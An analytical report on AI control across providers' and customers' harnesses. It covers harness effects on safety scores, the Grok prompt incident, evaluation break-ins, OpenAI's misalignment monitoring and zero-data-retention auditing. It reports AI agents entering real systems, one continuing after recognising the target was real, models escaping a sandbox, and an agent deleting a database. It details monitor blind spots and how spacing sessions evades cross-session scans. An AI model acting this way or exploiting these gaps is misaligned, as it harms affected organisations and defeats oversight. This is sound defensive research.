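The averages also hide opposite effects on different models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A provider therefore can't use a harness's measured effect on one model to correct another model's score. It also can't safely test the prompt and the harness separately. When Gringras tried another harness with GPT-5.2, a restrictive system prompt stopped the harness from working as designed in all ten cases.

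The study has one author, who built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Map-reduce still shows a drop of 5.6 points when Opus is excluded. More importantly, none of the questions gave a model the chance to sabotage anything, so the study provides little evidence about how a control protocol would perform in these harnesses.

A model can score very differently on agent tasks than in chat. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports a violation rate of 0.00 on harmful chat requests and 0.30 on AgentHarm, a test of harmful agent tasks. The two tests use different requests, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of a harness, but a customer who read only the chat score would have badly misjudged the model as an agent. On AgentDojo, which tests prompt injection (instructions planted in material the agent reads), the attack success rate was 0.33, a concern for an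 insurer whose agent reads letters from strangers.

Ruddell (2026), in *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, claims that identical "governance scaffolds" improved one model, had no effect on another and made a third worse. The paper's results don't support this, because they list one improvement and two models with no change. The improvement is "qualitative" because the test software didn't record the score. The scaffolds were prompts and formatting rules, with no tools or permissions, and the test measured accuracy on reasoning tasks in models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. The starting scores of 25% and 50% match the three and six domains out of twelve that the models passed, so one more pass would have raised a score by about eight points. The same harness can affect models differently, but Gringras provides far better evidence for this.

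### Grok and the instructions nobody meant to send

The best-known failure caused by a changed prompt happened at a provider, xAI. In July 2025, Grok's account on X posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. *Groks instructies*, a page on a Dutch-language site, reproduces the explanation xAI published afterward.

xAI says it first tests a new model alone, then connects it to the X account's software and tests the whole system, including the special system prompt and the tools. But at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code upstream of the account began adding old instructions to the model's input. xAI noticed the bad replies the next morning and switched the account off at 3:13 pm, about 16 hours after the update.

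xAI experimented with the added text to find out which lines were responsible, and blamed three. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The other two told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI found that these lines made Grok put engagement ahead of its values and go along with whatever users had already written, including hate speech.

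Two of the three lines could appear in any company's prompt. A reviewer would probably approve if the insurer told its model to match the tone of each letter and sound human, but the same instruction might make the model too agreeable when a dishonest claimant writes an angry, confident letter.

xAI described the cause as independent of the underlying language model, but its owner, Elon Musk, gave a different account. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* reproduces a post in which he wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming in from the foundation model. Willison (2025) quotes a similar objection from Ian Bicking, who argued that a small change to the prompt couldn't push other companies' models this far.

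Both explanations can be true. The old instructions may have set off the behaviour, and Grok's training may have determined how bad it got. For a control evaluation, the important point is that the model received different text from the system prompt xAI had tested. Checking the approved prompt file wouldn't have revealed the difference. The provider or customer has to compare the approved text with the complete text that reaches the model, including everything the harness adds.

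xAI deleted the instructions, reran its tests with simulations of the posts that had caused trouble, and added new checks before release. It could do this within days because it controlled the model, the prompt and the account. A customer that finds a similar fault may control only the prompt.

### Tests that reached real organisations

Such errors also occur in evaluations. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

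The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to find a piece of secret information on another machine. The prompt told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access. In fact, the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the environment. Neither had noticed. The three models reacted differently when they came across evidence that their targets were real:

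| Model | What it did | How it reacted to the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Entered the systems of a real company whose web domain matched the fictional target's name, in four runs | Recognised in all four that the system was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems | Considered that it might be on the real internet, then decided it was still in a simulation |
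| An internal research model | Entered one company's application after scanning about 9,000 targets | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure. That conclusion suits the company that trained the models, and it fits Opus 4.7 poorly, since that model carried on after recognising that the system was real. But the prompt gave all three models false information, and an accurate prompt might have prevented the attacks. Anthropic also says the safeguards on its released models, which it had switched off for these tests, would have blocked the attacks.

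Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI also reached outside organisations during tests with Irregular. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*, an Irregular spokesperson traced Meta's incident to the same issue as Anthropic's. Irregular told Semafor that this was not a "sandbox escape" and that it had no open issues. Sharing a testing firm gives developers access to specialist environments, but one wrong assumption can then affect several companies' results.

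Accurate documentation wouldn't have prevented every incident that summer, because two of the environments also needed stronger limits. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had given it internet access on purpose. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw to get out of their environment.

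The earliest of Anthropic's three incidents dates from April, so the mistake went unnoticed for about three months at two organisations that specialise in testing AI. A customer's description of its own harness is unlikely to be more reliable. If *q* is the probability that the real environment matches the documented one, and ε is the bound for the documented one, the most a provider can claim is

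**Pr(*U*) ≤ *q*ε + (1 − *q*)**

In the second term, harm is certain whenever the description is wrong. With a bound of one in a thousand and a 98% chance that the description is right, the total is about 2.1%, or 21 times the tested bound. Even if a wrong description led to harm only one time in ten, the total would be about three in a thousand. Halving ε would barely reduce either total. Checking the description would help much more, and some checks are simple. Anthropic says that validating every route to the internet before the tests and watching the logs as they ran would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

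### A few demanding environments

There are far too many customer environments for a provider to avoid these gaps by testing each one. If each of the eight parts of a harness had only three settings, there would be 6,561 combinations. Testing each combination with 300 red-team attempts of ten minutes each would take about 328,000 hours in total. Customers could also change their prompts the day after testing.

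A realistic copy of the insurer's environment would also be hard to build. It would need the claims database, the payment system and the staff who answer approval requests. The insurer may be unable to share medical records for this purpose, and the provider could only guess how carefully a tired claims handler reads the fiftieth request of the day. Anthropic uses outside partners even for its own cybersecurity tests, partly because they offer more diverse environments than it could build alone.

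A provider could argue that it doesn't need to test every customer's setup, only a few demanding environments in which the model has a shell, write access, long memory, several sub-agents, the best available context management and a simulated internet. If the safeguards hold there, they should also hold for a customer whose agent can do less. The same reasoning supports testing with an attacker stronger than any customer's model. It works well for tools, permissions and network access, because removing them usually leaves a model with fewer ways to do harm.

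It works less well for the other parts. A simpler harness may lack an approval step or give the monitor less to read. Safety scores stayed almost level as Gringras's harnesses became more complex, then fell with map-reduce, where one design choice removed information. The provider should therefore add some environments that are awkward rather than powerful, such as one that summarises instructions badly or splits a task among sub-agents that can't see each other's work. No general test will include every customer's most dangerous tool.

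When part of a customer's setup falls outside the tested range, the provider can ask for narrower permissions instead of more testing. Without its shell, the insurer's agent would have less power than the one in the demanding test, except for the tool that pays claims. Until someone has tested that tool, a member of staff could check each payment before it goes out. If half of the 4,000 weekly letters led to a payment and each check took a minute, this would take about 33 hours of staff time a week.

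## Monitoring by the provider and monitoring in the customer's harness

The insurer's own software holds a payment before it goes out, so a claims handler can stop it. The provider cannot hold the payment. It monitors the text that passes between the harness and the model, so the provider and the customer each have evidence that the other lacks.

### One deletion from prompt to effect

Suppose a claimant withdraws her claim and asks the insurer to erase her details. The model tries to do this with a shell command, but the command matches everyone with her surname.

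| Step | What the provider can read | What the harness can record |
|---|---|---|
| The harness sends the letter, the system prompt and the list of tools | All of it | All of it, plus any approvals kept elsewhere at the insurer |
| The model reasons and requests a shell command | The reasoning and the command | The command, but usually not the full reasoning |
| The harness runs the command or refuses it | Nothing | The decision, and who approved it |
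| The command deletes 1,240 records instead of one | Nothing | The deletion, if the developers log database changes |
| The harness returns a result | Only the text it sends back, such as "done" | The full output |
| The harness gives the rest of the task to another company's model | Nothing | Both models' requests |

The provider receives a result only when the harness sends its next request. If the deletion is the last step and the harness then closes the task, the provider never learns whether the command ran. It also can't check the word "done" against the database.

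The right-hand column lists what a harness could record, but a developer in a hurry may log only errors, and this command produced none. The insurer would then have no better record of the 1,240 deletions than the provider has.

### Strengths of each position

| | Provider's monitor | Monitor in the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Reasoning, requested actions, similar cases at other customers | Real effects, and work done by other models |
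| Speed | Can hold a response for a check, or review it afterwards | Can check each action before it runs |
| Power to block | Can end a conversation or suspend an account | Can refuse an action, cancel a queued payment or revoke a password |
| Independence | Outside the customer's control and the agent's reach | The customer can switch it off, and an agent with a shell might be able to alter it |
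| Knowledge of what the customer authorised | Only what the conversation contains | Can look up approvals and company policy |

If the provider hides the model's reasoning, the customer has to build a weaker monitor from actions and answers alone. The provider can also recognise rare failures sooner. If the model mishandles one letter in 100,000, the insurer will have about two cases a year and may take them for unrelated mistakes. A provider with 1,000 similar customers will have about 40 a week. Evidence from real use is valuable because tests can overstate or understate how often a model misbehaves. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that some models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, and describes testing across more harnesses as work in progress.

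How quickly a provider can intervene depends partly on how much delay it will accept. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes automated checks that can run before a response is returned and can withhold the content from the customer. A similar check on tool requests would stop a harmful command before it reached the harness. It would also delay every action it covered, and the provider still wouldn't know whether the customer had approved the command.

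### What OpenAI's customers get

OpenAI's misalignment monitoring runs asynchronously, which means that the agent carries on working while the review takes place. Whether OpenAI can stop the agent depends on how the customer's software connects to the model. OpenAI's developer guide, in its September 2026 version, sets out the coverage for the models that the system monitors:

| How the software sends requests | Does OpenAI review them? | Can OpenAI stop the conversation automatically? |
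|---|---|---|
| Responses API with persisted reasoning, WebSockets or OpenAI's compaction | Yes | Yes |
| Responses API with none of these | Yes | No, it can only send alerts |
| Chat Completions API | No, though other safety checks apply | No |

OpenAI can identify a new request as the continuation of a conversation it has flagged if the conversation uses persisted reasoning (which carries the model's reasoning over from one request to the next), compaction, or a WebSocket (a connection that stays open between requests). Without any of these, OpenAI can flag one request but has no reliable way to block the next.

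Developers choose between these options for reasons that have little to do with safety. Suppose three insurers give GPT-6 Astra the same tools and system prompt. One uses compaction because it improves results on long tasks. Another stores its own conversation history so that it can change vendors easily, and the third still runs code written for Chat Completions. If Astra sends the same faulty deletion command at all three, OpenAI could stop the conversation at the first and send an alert to the second. At the third, this system wouldn't review the command.

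The second insurer receives the alert only if it has set up a webhook, an address on its own server where OpenAI can send notices. Without one, the agent is still monitored, but the developer isn't alerted. Setting up a webhook doesn't turn on automatic stopping.

Alerts can also go missing inside a company. According to OpenAI's help page, companies configure webhooks for each API project and, separately, for their ChatGPT and Codex workspaces. When the insurer's developers use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the alerts go to the project if they use an API key and through the workspace if they sign in with ChatGPT. Only a workspace owner can set up the workspace's webhook.

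OpenAI's descriptions of the coverage don't quite match. The help page mentions monitoring only for Responses API requests that use one of the three mechanisms, so a customer that relies on alerts but uses none of these mechanisms should confirm that it receives alerts. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI states that it added monitoring to "all tool-using inference" in the model's external deployment. Yet OpenAI's safety guide for developers includes sample code that calls Astra through Chat Completions. The sample uses no tools, but the claim about "all" tool use holds only if no customer gives Astra tools through that interface. OpenAI's later *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, more cautiously refers to monitoring across "most internal and external deployment settings".

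Coverage also depends on the model. The help page describes the system as a safeguard for Astra models, which leaves out the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models that OpenAI's remaining customers have been fine-tuning. Customers who fine-tune therefore don't get this check on what their agents do, whichever interface they use.

### After OpenAI flags an action

Because the review runs alongside the agent, a harmful action may be over before anyone flags it. If an agent acts every four seconds and the review takes a minute, the agent can complete about 15 more actions before the review finishes, as many as the insurer's model takes to deal with a whole letter. A stop after one minute would have come too late to save PocketOS's database. OpenAI states that stopping a request doesn't undo earlier actions.

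The customer's software also has to respond correctly to the stop. If OpenAI blocks a request before the answer begins, the harness receives an error with the code "misalignment_policy_violation". If the answer has already begun, the error can arrive partway through. According to the guide, developers should send no further actions for that conversation, keep the relevant records and avoid retrying automatically. A harness that treats every error as a network fault would retry automatically and might start the same task again in a new conversation.

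The alert itself contains only an identification number, which the customer's software uses to retrieve a short description of the type of concern. For customers with zero data retention, that description may be blank. One field shows whether OpenAI registered a block, but a value of "true" doesn't confirm that the agent stopped. The insurer would have to check its own task and tool records to find out.

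OpenAI warns that the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate work, and the API offers no general way to resume a stopped conversation. If the insurer processed 200 letters in one conversation, a false alarm at letter 150 would force staff to work out which changes the agent had made and restart work on the remaining 50. Using a separate conversation for each letter would limit the interruption to one claim.

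### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a four-layer monitoring system for the company's internal work. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, explains what each layer does. The first uses probes on the model's activations, set to catch as much as possible even if that means many false alarms. A reviewer model then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If the case still looks worrying, an investigating agent can read the full history and run code in a sandbox to reconstruct what happened. On sensitive workloads, a further automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

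OpenAI can make that last comparison for its internal agents because it owns the machines on which they act, so it has the data for both columns of the table on the faulty deletion. When an API customer runs an agent, the equivalent logs are on the customer's servers.

The reviewer model also receives a random 5% of the traffic that the probes didn't flag. This adds little protection. If the probes missed 200 out of 1,000 harmful actions, the sample would contain about ten of them, raising the share that reaches the reviewer from 80% to 81%. The sample is mainly useful for measuring the probes' performance, since those ten would show OpenAI that its probes were missing harmful actions.

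For models at least as capable as Astra, OpenAI monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment in which the model has tools. It also monitors all internal use of Codex. The most urgent alerts usually reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes. In August, the company aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

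Human response to alerts is less complete. Diario TI reports that because of false alarms, only alerts from frontier training can wake someone at any hour. Staff handle other alerts during working hours, and OpenAI has turned off such notifications for internal Codex traffic. Monitoring every Codex task therefore doesn't mean that a person is ready to step in, and Codex is the closest internal equivalent of a customer's coding agent. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would automatically pause activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

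OpenAI tested the expanded system by replaying the activity from the July attack on Hugging Face. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, which was more than 30 hours before the original agents breached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI ran this reconstruction itself, already knowing what had happened. A September incident is better evidence because it was live. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors flagged a model's unauthorised internet access within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

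During the original Hugging Face incident, OpenAI hadn't switched on its misalignment monitors for the evaluations in which the attack began, so better detection would have made no difference there. It also wouldn't help customers who send requests through an interface without monitoring.

The safety overview says Astra's external monitoring "parallels our internal setup". Both systems monitor reasoning and tool use, but Diario TI reports that OpenAI routinely passes only internal cases to its own human reviewers. The external system can pause a conversation or notify the customer. If the customer's setup allows only alerts and nobody has configured a webhook, a flag may reach no one who can act on it.

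The overview also calls alignment the "primary lever" for preventing misaligned behaviour, with monitoring as an additional layer. A control argument can't rely mainly on alignment, so the customer shouldn't treat this monitoring as a complete control protocol.

### Misuse checks and cloud resellers

Providers also monitor customers for misuse. A misuse monitor checks whether a customer wants something forbidden, while a misalignment monitor checks whether an agent has departed from what the customer wanted. The insurer's faulty deletion would pass a misuse check because nobody involved had bad intentions. A provider can have one kind of monitor without the other, as Anthropic did when it wrote its February report on sabotage risk.

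Customers who buy a model through a cloud company are also subject to that company's checks. Alvarez (2025), in *unexpected OpenAI API Resource Block*, reported that, according to an error message, Microsoft's Azure service had temporarily blocked the customer's whole Azure resource over behaviour that might violate the content policy. Alvarez denied any violation but said that medical students on the platform might upload explicit medical terms. Alvarez had expected Azure to refuse only the offending request.

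This is one customer's account of a dispute, but it is relevant to an insurer because its letters describe injuries in detail. A block on the whole resource would stop work on every claim at once, whereas OpenAI's misalignment system stops a single conversation. OpenAI's guide covers requests to its own API, so a reseller's customer should ask which company reviews its agent's actions and what that company can stop.

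### Blocking in the harness, reviewing at the provider

Provider monitoring and harness monitoring work best together if the harness checks risky actions before they run and the provider independently reviews the whole conversation. OpenAI similarly advises customers to keep human approval for consequential actions even when its monitoring is on.

The insurer's harness would allow only a short list of commands. It would hold deletions and large payments until a second model or a member of staff approved them. After each action, it would report the actual effect in the conversation, such as "1,240 records deleted" rather than "done", so that the provider's monitor could read it. It would also include the reference number of any approval. The provider could use that number to judge the outcomes the insurer itself has listed, but not those the provider forbids everywhere.

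To see what each check contributes, suppose the harness blocks 80% of harmful actions before they run and the provider's later review catches 90%, with independent errors. A deletion is over in seconds. Copying the claims records to an outside server takes several hours, so a later stop can still prevent most of the damage. The table gives the chance that each kind of harm goes through:

| Checks in place | Immediate deletion | Slow copying of records |
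|---|---|---|
| Harness and provider | 20% | 2% |
| Harness only | 20% | 20% |
| Provider only | 100% | 10% |
| Neither | 100% | 100% |

If the provider can only send alerts and staff act on half of them in time, the 2% becomes 11%. The two monitors' errors may also not be independent. If both monitors are similar language models reading the same text, the harness might miss everything the provider misses, which would raise the 2% to 10%. A harness check based on fixed rules, such as a limit on how many records a command can change, is less likely to miss the same actions as the provider's monitor.

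The insurer can make the provider's review more useful by delaying actions that are hard to reverse. For example, the database could mark claims as deleted and erase them only after 24 hours. Deletions would then resemble the slow case in the table, and the chance of losing the records would fall from 20% to 2%. Approved claims already aren't paid until that night, so the insurer would only have to hold those approved in the last hour before payment until the following night.

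The delay helps only if an alert reaches the part of the system that carries out the delayed action. OpenAI can end the conversation, but it can't remove a payment from the insurer's queue. The insurer would have to connect the alerts to the queue so that an alert freezes every pending change from that conversation until a staff member has reviewed it.

Only the provider's review lets anyone outside the insurer notice that a developer has switched off the harness's checks, and possibly nobody else reads the model's reasoning. If the harness has no checks, every fast action depends on the model behaving well, and the provider has to guess what the insurer authorised.

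The insurer can measure its own 80% by running harmful commands against a copy of the database, but it has no similar way to check the provider's 90%. OpenAI's October account gives no detection rates, according to Diario TI, so a customer using OpenAI's monitoring can't yet calculate the 2% for a real deployment. Until the customer has a figure for the provider's review, its own evidence supports only the bound for the harness.

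## Zero data retention and the auditing of past activity

A provider can review a past conversation only if someone has kept it. Many business customers buy access under zero data retention (ZDR), a contract term under which the provider doesn't store prompts and responses after processing them. ZDR still allows live screening. The Indian Express describes OpenAI's existing checks for these customers as automated and limited to one session at a time. After a session ends, the provider has no record to review, except for images that may show child sexual abuse, which US law requires OpenAI to report.

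### What an audit needs

A live monitor can work with the current conversation, but an audit of past activity also needs stored transcripts, links between related sessions, and a person who is allowed to read what the software flags.

In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gives an example of why links between conversations matter. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. A security engineer could ask either question, but together they may point to an attack.

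An audit of past activity can also use knowledge that nobody had when the activity took place. When Anthropic searched its old test runs in July 2026, it found break-ins going back to April. If it had deleted every record after 30 days, the records of the April runs would have been gone.

### Ten weak signs

Suppose the insurer's harness uses a separate conversation for each claims letter. A misaligned model that wants to close claims quickly refuses 33% of borderline claims, while an honest one refuses 20%. A refusal is therefore 1.65 times as likely to come from the misaligned model, and each one multiplies the odds of misconduct by that number:

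**Odds after *n* refusals = starting odds × 1.65ⁿ**

If the insurer starts out thinking there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its model is misaligned, the refusals add up as follows.

| Linked sessions, each with a refusal | Odds multiplied by | Probability of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 0.16% |
| 5 | 12 | 1.2% |
| 10 | 150 | 13% |
| 20 | 22,000 | 96% |

A system that retains nothing between sessions never gets past the first row. Even if it read 4,000 letters a week for a year, it would have grounds for at most a faint suspicion about any of them.

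Linking also reduces false alarms. A monitor without memory that raised an alert at every refusal would flag an honest model on one borderline claim in five. If a monitor with memory alerts only after the odds have risen 150-fold, an honest model has at most a 1 in 150 chance of triggering it, however long the monitor runs.

Real evidence would build up more slowly than in the table. A misaligned model approves most borderline claims too, and each approval lowers the odds by about 16%, so reaching 150 would typically take around 108 borderline claims. The refusals also have to be independent. If all ten rest on the same badly worded policy clause, they are hardly better evidence than one.

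The monitor doesn't need the old letters to compute this sum. It could delete each letter and keep only the running score, which would still reach 150 and would reveal very little about any claimant. But without the letters, nobody could check whether the refusals were wrong or search for a pattern discovered later, and these are better reasons for keeping transcripts than computing the sum.

### From June to November 2026

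Anthropic was the first of the two companies to end ZDR for its strongest models. On 9 June 2026 it began keeping prompts and outputs from Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 for 30 days. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards and is generally available. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the rule applies on every platform that offers these models, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Anthropic extended the rule to the 5.1 versions on 31 August and the 5.2 versions on 9 November. Older Claude models stay under customers' existing terms, and Anthropic also exempted the latest version of Opus, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

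In an August risk report, Anthropic predicted that customers would dislike its retention policy and that the policy could hurt its business if competitors didn't follow. Anthropic still called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". About a week later, on 19 August, OpenAI promised to keep offering zero data retention on its frontier models and previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for finding patterns across sessions without letting its staff read them.

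On 1 September Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable with ZDR for their own internal business applications. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that an early version reached customers on 23 November. For nearly three months, some customers could use Fable without the stored record that Anthropic had called essential in August. Anthropic limited the risk by choosing the customers, keeping its live classifiers on and reserving the right to withdraw the arrangement.

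### Where the records are and who can read them

All three arrangements allow software to compare sessions. They differ mainly in who holds the text and who can open it after an alert.

| | Anthropic's 30-day retention | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the text | Anthropic's systems, or Amazon's or Google's cloud | The customer's own cloud account | The customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's in encrypted form |
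| Encryption keys | Customer-managed keys optional | Customer | Customer |
| What the software scans | Stored requests and outputs together | A rolling window of traffic | Related interactions |
| What the provider's staff get after an alert | The transcript, through approved reviewers | An alert without the transcript | The category and severity |
| What the customer gets | Optional log of staff access | An alert with details of the transcripts | The full alert |

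Under the June rule, Anthropic's staff can't read stored conversations by default. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that a small set of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags one, and that each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. Flagged content can stay for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, a critical analysis from early September.

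Enterprise Frontier Safeguards keeps the 30-day retention period but stores the records in the customer's own cloud account. There, the cloud company runs Anthropic's software to scan them for signs of sophisticated attacks. If the software finds any, both the customer and Anthropic receive an alert, but only the customer can open the conversations that triggered it. Customer storage, customer encryption keys and fully automated review are separate options, so Anthropic's access may differ between customers of the same system.

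It isn't clear how far back each scan goes. Metz reports "occasional 15-minute scans", which could mean that each scan takes 15 minutes or covers 15 minutes of traffic. In the second case, ten suspicious sessions a day apart would never appear in the same scan. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic hasn't published the length of its rolling window, so outsiders can't work out what an attacker could hide by spacing sessions apart. Even if a scan covered all 30 days, an attacker who ran one session every four days would leave only seven or eight in the store, enough to multiply the odds by about 33 or 55, compared with 150 for ten sessions.

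OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems read related interactions and send OpenAI a narrow signal about the type of activity. OpenAI uses the signal to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate in its own records and may choose to share the text, for example to appeal. OpenAI was also developing a version that stores the text on OpenAI's machines, encrypted with keys that its staff don't have.

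OpenAI planned to publish a technical white paper on the system in September but doesn't appear to have done so by late November. The rollout to a small group of companies did begin in September, according to the Russian technology site iXBT. The paper matters because encrypted text must be decrypted before software can search it, so a promise that no employee can read the text leaves open what the company's programs can read and send out. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* found no independent audit of either design.

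One technical answer is remote attestation, in which the hardware gives cryptographic proof of which program it is running. An outside expert could inspect that program once, and customers could then check that the same program is handling their data. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the OpenAI engineer who leads this work, lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the remaining difficulties. Updates are difficult because a provider that learns of a new attack wants to change its scanner the same day, while the customer wants someone to inspect the new version before it reads any data.

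OpenAI is now trying to hide the text during processing as well. On 25 November it announced a pilot of Private Inference. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) describes this as running the model on isolated hardware whose security outsiders can verify. Live monitors would then have to run inside that hardware too to read the text. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it will do this, according to *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, a Chinese news report by IT之家.

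### Why customers object to retention

Customers who want ZDR handle confidential material. Law firms hold privileged advice, which they may have to keep from outsiders to preserve its legal protection. Banks hold confidential information about their clients, and hospitals and drug companies hold medical records and safety reports. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, many regulated firms accept that a person should check the flags but say the reviewer must be one of their own staff, already trained and cleared for that material.

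Retention by the provider also creates work for the customer. A firm that lets another company hold its data may have to notify all its own customers and change its contracts. In Europe it also has to satisfy the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) and the rules for health and financial records. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* calls storage by the provider "awkward to sign off" under those rules.

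Stored text can also leak, or a court can demand it. In *The New York Times*' copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said this didn't affect ZDR customers, because it had never kept their data. If the provider kept the insurer's data for 30 days, it would hold about 17,000 letters at any time, many with medical details from people who had never chosen to deal with an AI company.

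The June rule also hindered independent benchmarking. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its private test questions.

Customer-held records address most of these objections, but they suit some customers better than others. Anthropic consulted more than 100 organisations, including every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. Help Net Security notes that these were large, self-selected buyers, and that a firm using the system has to staff its own alert queue. A big bank already has a security team to review alerts, while the insurer might have one person who looks at them on weekday mornings.

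### An alert without a transcript

Automated detection across sessions can survive all of this. The provider loses the ability to find out whether a particular alert is right.

Suppose 200 customers trigger a serious cyber alert in a month, and 20 of them are hostile. Reviewers with transcripts could clear most of the 180 honest ones. If the provider has only each alert's category and severity, it must either act on an alert that is right one time in ten or ask the customers to share the text. If 90% of the honest customers and 20% of the hostile ones agree, 34 refuse, of whom 16 are hostile. Hostile customers then make up 47% of those who refuse, compared with 10% of everyone who triggered an alert.

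That works poorly for the customers who most want ZDR. A law firm, for example, may be unable to share the text even if it is innocent. If only half the honest customers agree, 106 customers refuse, and only 15% of those are hostile. The Indian Express notes that OpenAI gave little detail on how it will handle false positives.

A hostile customer that holds the records can also tamper with them. It could delete the worst conversations, or hand over harmless ones on appeal. The provider could detect this by keeping a keyed fingerprint of every exchange, a short code that reveals nothing about the text but no longer matches if the text is changed. If a record were missing, its code would have no matching text. Neither company's announcement mentions such a check.

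Separate stores make it harder to link customers. If a thief spreads ten suspicious sessions over five companies' stolen keys, each company's store contains two, which multiply the odds by only 2.7. Under the June rule, Anthropic could compare all five accounts, but a scanner that works within one store and reports only strong signals would miss the pattern. The companies might still be better protected against stolen keys overall, since Anthropic's scanner looks for signs of key theft and alerts the victim.

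Unexpected failures also become harder to research. A provider that suspects a new kind of misconduct could run an updated scanner on the transcripts its customers store, but it has to know roughly what to look for. People learn much of what they get from transcripts by reading something odd that no scanner was set to find.

### Misuse detection and misaligned agents

Both companies mention misaligned agents when they explain why they need to look across sessions. Anthropic refers to "autonomous misbehavior", and OpenAI gives the example of an agent that continues after being told to stop. Yet the signals Anthropic lists are attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and signs of stolen credentials, and OpenAI's post mostly describes its output as a sign of potential misuse.

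Such systems would probably catch a misaligned agent whose conduct looks like an attack. If the insurer's model used a password from a letter to enter a hospital's records, a cyber detector could flag the intrusion whether or not a person had asked for it. But the model in the earlier example refuses valid claims, and a detector built to find hackers isn't designed to score refusals. Catching it would take a detector that had access to the insurer's policies and compared many decisions. Neither company has published a detection rate for this kind of failure.

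However, sending alerts to the customer works rather well for misaligned agents, because an honest customer can compare the transcript with what its staff authorised. The same alert would tip off a hostile customer. Anthropic and OpenAI have thus built detectors mainly for misuse but send the details to the customer, who is best placed to deal with misalignment.

OpenAI's separate misalignment monitoring targets the right problem, but its alerts to ZDR customers may not describe what went wrong. The insurer could learn that there was a problem in a conversation and have to identify it from its own logs, because nobody at OpenAI could read the text. A customer that wants ZDR therefore has good reason to keep full records itself, including the results of every tool call. Those records may still lack the model's hidden reasoning. Anthropic's help page refers to prompts and completions and OpenAI's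 post to prompts and responses, so it is unclear whether the text they scan includes that reasoning.

Moving the records to the customer can also put them within the agent's reach. At PocketOS, an agent with an overly broad token deleted a live database and its backups. If the insurer kept its monitoring records in the same cloud account as its claims database, a misaligned model with shell access might be able to erase the evidence against itself. The insurer can prevent this by keeping the records in a separate account that the agent's credentials can't open, using storage where nobody can change or delete a record for 30 days.

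Customer-held records could also help monitor a fine-tuned model. The provider's software could score the actions where they are stored and send back only the scores. Once the customer's reviewers had removed any harmful actions, the remaining scores would be enough to estimate a new threshold.

The customer and provider can also test the cross-session scanner without exposing real data. With the provider's agreement, the insurer could plant 50 invented sequences, each with ten suspicious sessions spread over several weeks, and count how many trigger an alert. If 45 did, the measured detection rate would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 79% to 96%. The sequences should include wrongful refusals and false payments as well as hacking, because a misuse detector is most likely to miss the first two.

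## How providers screen fine-tuning jobs

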